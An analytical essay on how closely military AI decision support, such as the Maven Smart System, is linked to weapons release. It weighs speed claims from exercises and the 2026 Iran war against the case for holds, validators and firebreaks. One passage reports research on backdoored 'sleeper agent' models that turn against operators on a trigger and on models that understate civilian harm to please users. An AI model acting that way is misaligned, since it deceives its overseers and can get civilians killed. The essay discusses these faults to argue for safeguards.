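# Design choices that separate AI advice from military action

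## How AI advice reaches a weapon, and what coupling means

A military decision support system is software that analyses data and offers a commander assessments or options, but has no authority to act on them. Older systems mostly did calculations, such as how many bombs of a given type it would take to destroy a bridge. Since 2017 the United States has added AI models that pick out possible targets in drone video and satellite images, and more recently language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose and propose courses of action. An AI model used this way is an advisory model, meaning that its output informs a decision but cannot carry it out.

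The degree of separation between a model and a weapon depends on the people and steps between them. If an analyst reads the model's output and phones a colleague, who types an order into a different machine, the separation is at least two people and some minutes. If the output and the order button share a screen, it may be a few clicks. Designers can restore some separation, but this slows the process down, and in a war a delay can mean a missed target or dead soldiers. People disagree about how much separation is worth the delay, and about whether it works at all.

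How closely AI advice is tied to military action matters partly because the advice can be wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed AI decision support for commanders and distinguished predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do. Predictions about people lack accurate models and directly observed data, and data about combat is scarce in any case. Language models can also give wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it, and users under stress are prone to accept it. Some wrong advice will therefore enter the process, and the design of the process determines how close it gets to causing military action.

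### The strike chain

The strike chain is the series of steps from detecting a possible target to hitting it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on targeting, lists the steps for a target that arises during operations as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step combines several jobs that software now does separately, so a longer list in plainer words is useful here: detect, identify, nominate, match a weapon, approve, release, assess.

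Suppose a drone films a truck that could be a missile launcher. Detection happens when a person or program picks it out. Staff then decide whether to pursue it at once, hand it to planners who work on a slower schedule, keep watching or drop it. If they find that they must not hit it, they can add it to a no-strike list. To identify the truck, they turn more sensors on it, work out its exact position and seek what doctrine calls positive identification, which is based on the target's observed characteristics. They also estimate how long the truck will stay where they can hit it. A sensor then has to follow the truck until the strike is over. If the sensor loses it, staff will probably have to work out its position again.

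To nominate the truck is to propose it as a target. Operations staff check the nomination against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Others match a weapon to the truck. They compare the available weapons, estimate the damage to the truck and anything near it, and make sure no friendly aircraft is in the way. Whoever holds release authority, the legal and technical power to order a weapon's use, decides whether to approve the strike. Where a strike may kill civilians, the Joint Chiefs do not allow the decision to come solely from "a mechanistic or numeric process", and the most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

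Release begins with an order, which the crew must receive and understand. They confirm the target and fire. In the assessment, sensors record what the weapon did, and a commander may authorise a second attack after a confirmed miss.

Under the Joint Chiefs' written guidance, staff can repeat steps in the chain and run several at once. The Joint Chiefs also warn that the "target" step can take a long time because it has many requirements to satisfy. Even before AI, an aircraft that carried both a good sensor and a weapon could run nearly the whole chain alone, with a much shorter approval.

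### Where the AI sits: the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took over the platform in 2026 and by November had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

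*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system in detail. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents feed one map. Computer-vision models, a type of AI that recognises objects in images, search the live video and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

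From there, the user can move a detection into a targeting workflow with three mouse clicks. The Pentagon's AI chief demonstrated this in a video, and Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile account, quotes his commentary, "left click, right click, left click". Another workflow generates courses of action. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike from the same interface and watch the effects through the same sensor feeds.

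Computer vision now does the detecting and part of the identifying, nominating a target takes a few clicks, and the ranking algorithm does much of the matching. A person still gives the approval. The AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that before the merger the work ran across eight or nine systems in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him giving the number of systems as "six, eight, ten".

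Language models came later and are less closely tied to any one step. Palantir supplies them through a software layer that lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, build assistants with access to the organisation's data, and write small functions that call a language model. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven at the agency that handles the Pentagon's satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. In one example that Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors went into Maven and then to a language-model agent, which recommended what to do next. In such a setup, a person may not look at the result until one model has processed the sensor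 data and a second has processed the first one's output.

Software can also narrow the last gap, between approval and the weapon. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, from conversations with Palantir, that parts of the company's platform can complete the connection from sensor to weapon once a human approves a target. In one example, a message goes over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot needs only to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the process and that each military chooses the degree of automation, within the law. These are a vendor's statements about what its product can do, which are weaker evidence than a record of how any force uses it, but they show that the degree of automation between approval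 and the weapon is largely configurable.

### Coupling

Coupling is how quickly and directly a change or failure in one part of a system forces a change in another. The idea in this form comes from Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of the near-catastrophe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A tightly coupled system has a fixed order of steps, no slack and little time to intervene, while a loosely coupled one allows steps to be delayed, reordered or replaced. AHRQ, the US agency for health care research, emphasises time in its summary of the book, saying that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has started. By that test, hospitals are tightly coupled and other health care organisations are not.

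The marks below follow Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry in which he restated the theory.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| No delay possible | Steps can wait |
| Fixed sequence | Order of steps can change |
| One route to the goal | Other methods available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or people | Spare resources possible |
| Buffers and backups only where someone designed them in | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
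| Few substitutes, all planned in advance | Substitutes also turn up by luck |

A dam is tightly coupled because when one component fails, nobody can stop the failure from spreading to others. A university is loosely coupled because another teacher can stand in for an absent one, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can retract a bad decision. A system's coupling can also change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once it was technically possible to keep aircraft in narrow lanes with set distances between them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that those distances give a controller time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

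Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see, or cannot understand in time. It is separate from coupling, since a dam is simple but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled.

Perrow argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however hard its staff try. At Three Mile Island, four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. The combination misled them, and half the core melted. In his chart of industries and activities, Perrow classes military early warning as complex and tightly coupled, and "military adventures", his phrase for campaigns, as complex but loosely coupled.

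He was pessimistic about remedies, and doubted in particular that extra safety devices help. Dulac and colleagues accept his two properties but not his pessimism. They argue that engineers can decouple a system, and that a simpler, decoupled design can usually meet the same basic goals. They also say that tightly coupled designs exist because they often do more, and do it more efficiently. Decoupling a strike chain involves the same tradeoff.

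### The chain before and after the merger

Published descriptions let us judge, but not measure, whether merging eight or nine systems into one tightened the strike chain on each of Perrow's criteria for tight coupling.

Delay is the clearest example. When the systems were separate, a detection waited at every boundary until someone transferred it to the next system. In Maven, a detection doesn't have to wait, though a user can still choose to leave it for an hour. Coupling also depends on the target as well as the software. A truck that will drive off in ten minutes sets a deadline for any chain, old or new, while a bunker sets none. The same system can therefore be tightly coupled when the target is the truck and quite loosely coupled when it is the bunker.

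The fixed sequence is the feature of coupling that fits least well. The software's workflow does lead the user from detection to target to course of action, with each stage opening the next, whereas the older doctrine let staff return to earlier steps. But part of the order was always fixed, since nobody can aim at a thing before locating it, and a military that buys the software has some control over how the workflow runs.

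A single fused picture leaves far fewer routes to the goal, at least if the old tools have really gone. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and even printouts from terminals in different locations. This was slow and frustrating, but an officer who distrusted one source could check another that did not share its faults. Slack has shrunk as well, because a much smaller staff can now do the same work, which leaves fewer people who could cover for a colleague or take a second look.

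Buffers are harder to judge. Someone who moved a detection by hand from one terminal to another had to look at it, and would sometimes have noticed that the supposed launcher was parked beside a school. That check was accidental, and the merged system keeps only the deliberate ones, label validation and approval. But people also transpose digits when they copy coordinates by hand, so the merger removed a source of errors as well as a chance to catch them. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, though its evidence covers output and staffing, not error rates. It remains unclear whether the accidental checks caught more errors than the copying caused.

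The last mark of tight coupling is that substitutes exist only if someone prepared them, whereas Perrow's loosely coupled systems tend to have one available already. In 2026 the Pentagon had no substitute ready for Claude, the language model behind Maven's tools. Claude's maker, Anthropic, was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. It refused contract terms that would have dropped its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on other models, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

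### Why modular software can still be tightly coupled

Palantir describes its platform as model-agnostic, meaning it works with many language models, and Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on just one. Software engineers would describe both as steps toward loose coupling, but they use the term differently from Perrow.

*Loose design-time coupling* (2024), a guide for programmers, defines two pieces of software as loosely coupled if a change to one rarely forces a change to the other, so separate teams can work without constant coordination. People usually mean this property when they call software modular. It concerns the months engineers spend building and altering a system, whereas Perrow's property concerns the minutes in which the system runs. Suppose a computer-vision model plugs into Maven through a standard interface, and an engineer can replace it in an afternoon.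 If the model labels a bus as a missile launcher, the label still crosses the interface at once, in valid form, and the ranking algorithm starts proposing aircraft to bomb the bus.

The arrangement before Maven was poorly modular but loosely coupled in Perrow's sense. Many of its sensors used custom data formats that were not readily compatible, so people had to relay information between machines, and an error in one machine had to get past a person to reach the next. Maven is more modular and, by most of the criteria above, more tightly coupled.

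Programmers do have concepts closer to Perrow's. In *(Un)coupling in distributed systems*, functional coupling depends on whether one process can still do its job when another is unavailable. A web shop can loosen this coupling by showing the standard catalogue price when its pricing service doesn't respond in time. The paper's second part covers coupling in time, which programmers can loosen by having processes leave messages for one another instead of waiting for replies. Both ideas apply to a strike chain, but they only address parts that are silent or slow. If the pricing service promptly returns a price of five cents for a television, the shop will display it. Wrong advice that arrives on time and in the right format is the harder problem for a military, and a backup that waits for a failure signal will not catch it.

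### Five ways to put separation back

Five design choices aim to loosen the chain, and each works on a different part of Perrow's table.

1. Keep advice apart from release authority. The advisory model reports to a person, or to a separate system under that person's control, who alone can order a strike. This reverses the fixed sequence, because an order no longer follows from a recommendation as a matter of course.

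2. Limit the model's output to typed actions, which are messages with a fixed form and a fixed list of permitted values. A validator, meaning ordinary non-AI software, accepts or rejects each message by written rules, and so supplies a buffer where the merger removed the accidental ones.

3. Add holds and recallable actions. A hold is a deliberate minimum wait between a recommendation and the step that follows it, and a recallable action is a step that someone can stop or undo after it has begun; both reverse the mark of no possible delay.

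4. Prepare fallback modes, simpler ways of working for the times when the AI is missing, wrong or cut off. They restore a second route to the goal and provide substitutes before anyone needs them.

5. Put firebreaks between analysis networks and the effector network, which is the communications and software that carry orders to weapons. A firebreak is a barrier that stops messages or failures in one network from reaching the other, so it acts as a buffer, and it also reverses something Perrow listed under complexity: subsystems with many interconnections become segregated ones.

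None of the five restores slack, and most use it up. A hold takes time that may not be available for a given target. A fallback mode needs people who have practised it, and a force that has already cut its targeting staff has fewer of them to spare. In Perrow's table, a deliberate, designed-in buffer such as a validator is itself a mark of tight coupling. A good validator adds a planned safeguard, but the chain still has no unplanned ones.

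## The case for a close link between advice and action

All five design choices take time, and people who favour a close link between advice and action think a military can spare time less than anything else. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made their view official policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior leaders on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates", and to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

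In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its makers and users intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, but he seems to have meant that a military should field a flawed model rather than wait for a better one. He gave no evidence for this. If there is a race, the judgement is plausible for most software, since engineers can patch a model after release and delay helps the enemy. It is less plausible when a flaw could lead to a strike on the wrong building, which a patch can't undo.

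Hegseth's memo is mostly about how quickly the department gets new models to its users, with a target of 30 days after a model's public release. That is separate from how quickly a unit moves from information to action, and a military could adopt a model within a month and still keep a long pause between the model's recommendations and any strike. But Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for the memo's main projects. A hold would lengthen the cycle time in every report, while the mistakes it prevented might not be recorded anywhere. He asked for measures of "mission impact" too, without saying whether avoided mistakes count. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could include a hold or a firebreak that exists only as department policy.

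In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, one of the memo's projects. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department promises that Agent Network will not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders will make every decision.

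On that description, every step before approval gets faster, and a person still gives the approval. The department did not say how long a commander should spend on each decision, or what should happen if options arrive faster than anyone can read them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes an intelligence security official from outside the programme, who said that tracking the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

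### Why minutes matter

The simplest argument for speed is that some targets move. If a truck that might be a missile launcher will drive off in ten minutes, a force whose strike chain takes an hour has no chance of hitting it, however good its checks are. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying in March 2026 that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". CSET also quotes Cooper as saying that humans will always decide what to shoot, and that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

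Missile defence often allows even less time. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reports that allied air defences intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles early in the 2026 war with Iran. A crew that waits for a second opinion on an incoming missile may lose the chance to fire. The case for a close link between advice and action is strong here, partly because a missile on a known path is easier to identify than a parked truck. But most strikes on buildings have no such deadline. The interceptions also provide little evidence about advisory models such as those in Maven, because air defence systems carried them out.

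Delay can also kill the soldiers who are waiting, because a launcher that survives another hour can fire at them and troops under attack need help quickly. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying the Washington Post, quotes a source who said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations" and that this reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The claim comes from one unnamed person and includes no estimate of how many American lives the speed saved.

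A 2019 strike in Syria involved a fleeting target and a possible danger to troops. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were focused there. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. If the men inside had been fighters, a slower system might have led to American deaths. But Barakat, who lost an arm in the strike, said that he and the two friends it killed were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection of the vehicle was correct but did not establish who was inside, and the commander had little time to find out during the raid.

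Some of the speed can come from gathering data faster rather than rushing a decision. In an interview that CSIS quotes, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the gathering, a team could finish sooner and still spend longer on the analysis. Merging the eight or nine systems also removed copying errors. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a history of how the Army developed Maven, Probasco calls the manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors", but gives no error rate to compare with the rate at which Maven's models mislabel things.

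This is probably the best argument for the merged system, but it doesn't require a close link to the weapon. The savings come from gathering and sharing data, which happen before approval, so a designer could keep most of them while adding a pause before release. The same is true of CSET's example. American planners work to a 72-hour timeline when preparing a day's air sorties, and CSET thinks AI could shorten it. The main obstacle is that much of the data sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, which can be fixed without linking a model more closely to a weapon.

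### Scarlet Dragon

Much of the evidence for Maven's speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has developed and tested the system since 2020. In the first exercise, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of an Army base, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Passing the target took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one minute, Brigadier General John Cogbill said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The improvement is real, but 743 minutes is a poor baseline because it comes from the corps's first attempt at a new digital method. An officer with a radio could presumably have passed on one tank's position in less than 12 hours.

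Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a smaller gain over a longer part of the process. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, said decisions that might have taken up to five hours now took one, and that accuracy had also improved.

In the best-known result, Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She does not say how performance was measured, and she deliberately left out operational details because the military was still using the system.

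The two cells also worked in very different conditions, one supporting an invasion and the other firing at practice targets. The figure of 20 leaves out the software developers, who came from at least 21 companies and whose help the soldiers sometimes needed. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, for example, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but the hundredfold ratio is not reliable.

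The smaller team matched the older one but didn't beat it, so the comparison doesn't measure speed either. A commander could use the freed staff to check targets. Army leaders seem to want to handle more targets instead. They hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

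### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military software team built planning tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. The battle managers worked through simulated problems with and without the tools. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH.

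| Experiment | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (2025) | Decide what actions are possible against an object | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid ones | Software errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2 (2025) | Match a weapon to a target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 10, against 3 | Accuracy on par with people, but some options not viable |
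| DASH 3 (2025) | Produce a course of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | No figure | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH (2026) | All three tasks together | Five or six jobs in the time one used to take | No figure | No figure |

Most of these figures come from Deb Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, so they are the organisers' own account of their results. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because battle managers in the first sprint worked without the tools before facing similar problems with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

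The second sprint produced far more options than anyone could check. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Only 70 per cent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid until an adjustment raised the figure to more than 90. At the 70 per cent rate, about 90 of 300 options would be invalid.

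The AI's bad plans were not obviously bad. Major General Robert Claude, who has no connection with the AI model Claude, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that, for the foreseeable future, a human would have to check the plans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Someone checking that plan has to know how the weapon works and what the weather is. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in the right checks, and expected later versions to do better.

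Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans in the third sprint were valid 97 per cent of the time, twice the human rate. The organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up). But they compared the best of several tools with people in general and did not publish the other tools' scores. The simulation still did not include weather, so staff announced its effects manually.

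Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operations, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. The organisers had also deliberately given people problems outside their normal training, such as electronic warfare, and about 20 pages of new material to remember under time pressure, so 48 per cent is probably a low estimate of what experienced planners achieve on familiar problems. Still, wars also present staffs with unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and software that retains everything it is given has an advantage in those conditions.

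The gains look much smaller once a person's work is part of the measurement. In the second sprint, the software produced options about 120 times faster than people did. In the first, where the Air Force timed human-machine teams reaching decisions, the gain was sevenfold. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that one captain at MASH said his team could finish five or six jobs in the 50 to 60 minutes that one had taken a week earlier. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that with these tools most of the remaining time goes on human reading and judgement, and that a force wanting another large gain in speed would have to spend less time on both.

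"Valid" also has a narrow meaning in these results. In the second sprint, the target was already identified, and the software only had to find a good weapon for it. A tactically valid plan can still direct that weapon at a house that someone has mistaken for a command post. The Air Force has run another sprint since MASH, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or validity.

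### Counting targets in Iran

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest real test so far. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but does not identify the earlier campaign or calculation behind the comparison. CSIS also cites Katrina Manson's book on Maven, in which an anonymous official at the Pentagon's satellite imagery agency said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, those gains would make targeting 50 times faster. The official may have had good internal data, but readers can't check the claim without a method or a definition of targeting speed.

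The first day is a particularly bad measure of how fast a force can process targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against that set of targets (The Washington Times, 2026). In the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, he refers to "hundreds of preplanned targets". Maven may have helped planners build the target list and assign weapons to it, but much of that work was done before the first day.

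The U.S. had struck just over 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, which suggests that the second day added only a few hundred. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000 by 12 March, or roughly 460 a day. Klare gives a White House figure of more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day. Keeping up that pace for more than five weeks takes a steady supply of new targets, so these totals support the claim about Maven better than the first day's count does, though they don't isolate Maven's contribution. Cooper credited AI with speeding up the work but did not name the systems his command used, as DefenseScoop noted.

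The number of targets struck per day measures the output of a whole campaign. It depends on how many aircraft, bombs and crews a force has, how far away they are and how well the enemy defends itself. American B-2 bombers flew 37-hour round trips to Iran, and on a flight that long, getting a plan in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes makes little difference. The number does not measure the time between detecting a target and hitting it, which is what matters for the truck.

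The total also doesn't show whether the strikes were right, since a strike on a school, such as the one at Minab on the first day, would add as much to it as a strike on a launcher. CENTCOM lists the types of targets, but not how many it destroyed, how many it hit twice or how many civilians died. It also doesn't give the number of proposed targets that staff rejected, which would be some evidence of how carefully people reviewed them.

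### Is faster targeting also more precise?

Supporters of a close link often claim that it improves accuracy as well as speed. Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, then commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, told Army Times that AI increases the "scale, speed and accuracy" of targeting (C4ISRNET, 2021). This is reasonable to expect, because a shorter gap between the last look at a target and the strike leaves less time for a truck to leave or a family to walk past. The Department of War similarly says Agent Network will let commanders act on the most current picture possible.

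Shabibi tested the claim with data from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes. Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Airwars counts strikes that people attribute to US forces, including many that the military has not confirmed, and gives a minimum number of deaths.

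Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards. Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

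Much of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths had only kept pace with strikes, the minimum death count would have risen to about 60 rather than 79. The rest reflects more deaths per strike, which is the part relevant to precision, but the evidence for it is thin. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent only about nine of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, so the difference between them could be chance.

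Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened the requirement that commanders have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Those changes alone could explain the whole increase. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare them with the others.

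The technology has changed a great deal since then, so a poor result for the first Maven models is weak evidence about Maven in 2026. Manson reports that those models sometimes detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, although they may have worked better in Somalia because engineers had trained them on drone footage from there. The study is still evidence against the idea that faster targeting reliably protects civilians, since total harm can rise even if each strike is planned as carefully as before. Shabibi notes that the increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's aims, which include finding more targets and hitting them sooner.

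The death counts are uncertain. An earlier Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, fewer than the 104 that Shabibi counts in four years. Shabibi's study may include strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, but The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which the command tracked allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

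Newer strikes could provide a better test because the models are more capable and the sample is larger. The United States carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and November 2026. But DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Outsiders therefore have even less official information to check whether faster targeting has become more precise.

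## The case for loosening the link

People who want a looser link mostly accept that AI speeds up targeting, but they worry about wrong recommendations that look right. Their argument has three premises: general-purpose models fail in ways that testing does not reveal; without pauses and checks between a model and a weapon, a wrong output can lead to a strike before anyone has worked out what went wrong; and those pauses and checks limit the damage even when nobody knows what the fault is. If all three hold, a good test record is not enough reason to remove them.

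### Faults that testing misses

Militaries have put automation close to weapons for decades. The Aegis and Patriot air defence systems run on if-then rules, and ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Both systems have had tragic accidents, but investigators could reconstruct the logic afterwards. Developers train modern AI models on examples instead of writing rules, so nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with an input unlike those it learned from.

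Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, illustrate this with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A military can test a model on a new landscape if it knows where it will fight, but testing for habits an enemy has not yet adopted is harder.

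Language models add another problem because one tool can be used for many different tasks. Probasco and colleagues describe early products advertised as able to identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, generate courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle, all through one chat window. Operators are likely to use such a tool for tasks on which nobody has tested it. Probasco and colleagues want developers to limit each system to a defined set of tasks, test it under varied conditions and tell users where it performs badly.

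An enemy can also plant a fault that tests are unlikely to find. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo from the think tank IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally until a trigger appears and then act against their operators. Research suggests that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures. A model may also give operators the answers they want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments, but the memo gives no case from a military operation.

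Many failures of military software have more ordinary causes. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The longer the system's computer ran, the less precisely it tracked missiles. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. A prompt update would probably have saved those soldiers, though slack would not have. The case is a good reason not to treat every accident in a complex, tightly coupled system as unforeseeable. It is weaker evidence about language models, because engineers can rarely trace a model's wrong answer to one error in the code and correct it.

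### How slack limits the damage

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that the harm a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is in its setting and how long a person takes to correct the failure. An operator can halt a system early if it stops after each task and waits for approval. If the system continues until someone intervenes, the operator first has to notice and understand the failure. In the worst case, a fully autonomous weapon could attack the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every weapon of the same type could fail in the same way at once.

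Scharre wrote about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and he treats human approval of each attack as the safeguard they lack. An advisory model already has that safeguard. His argument therefore applies to a system like Maven only to the extent that the person approving each attack has too little time or information to notice a mistake.

Suppose a model starts to label buses as missile launchers. A unit strikes six of the model's targets an hour, and assessing each strike takes an hour, so the unit hits six buses before it learns of the mistake. If it had to wait for each assessment before striking another target of the same kind, it would hit only one bus, even if nobody knew why the model was wrong. But when the model is right, this rule means the unit strikes one launcher an hour instead of six.

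Slack has to give people a chance to learn something before the next irreversible step. Delaying every strike by an hour would help here only if a warning could arrive from elsewhere in the meantime, perhaps from a second sensor or an analyst who knows the bus route. Otherwise, the unit would still hit six buses before the first assessment came back.

Errors can also spread beyond the strike chain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, warns that a flawed model's mistakes could pass through connected systems and grow. The mislabelled buses might enter a count of enemy launchers near a border, and that count might enter an assessment of whether the enemy is about to attack. Leaders reading the assessment may not know that AI contributed to it. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work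 that supports nuclear planning. He gives no recorded case of errors spreading this way, and he sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues more broadly in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority is not the same as security, though he understands why the US military wants better technology than its rivals. He expects complex and opaque technologies to produce accidents, unplanned interactions and sabotage, and lists careful design, contingency planning and international cooperation as ways to reduce the risk.

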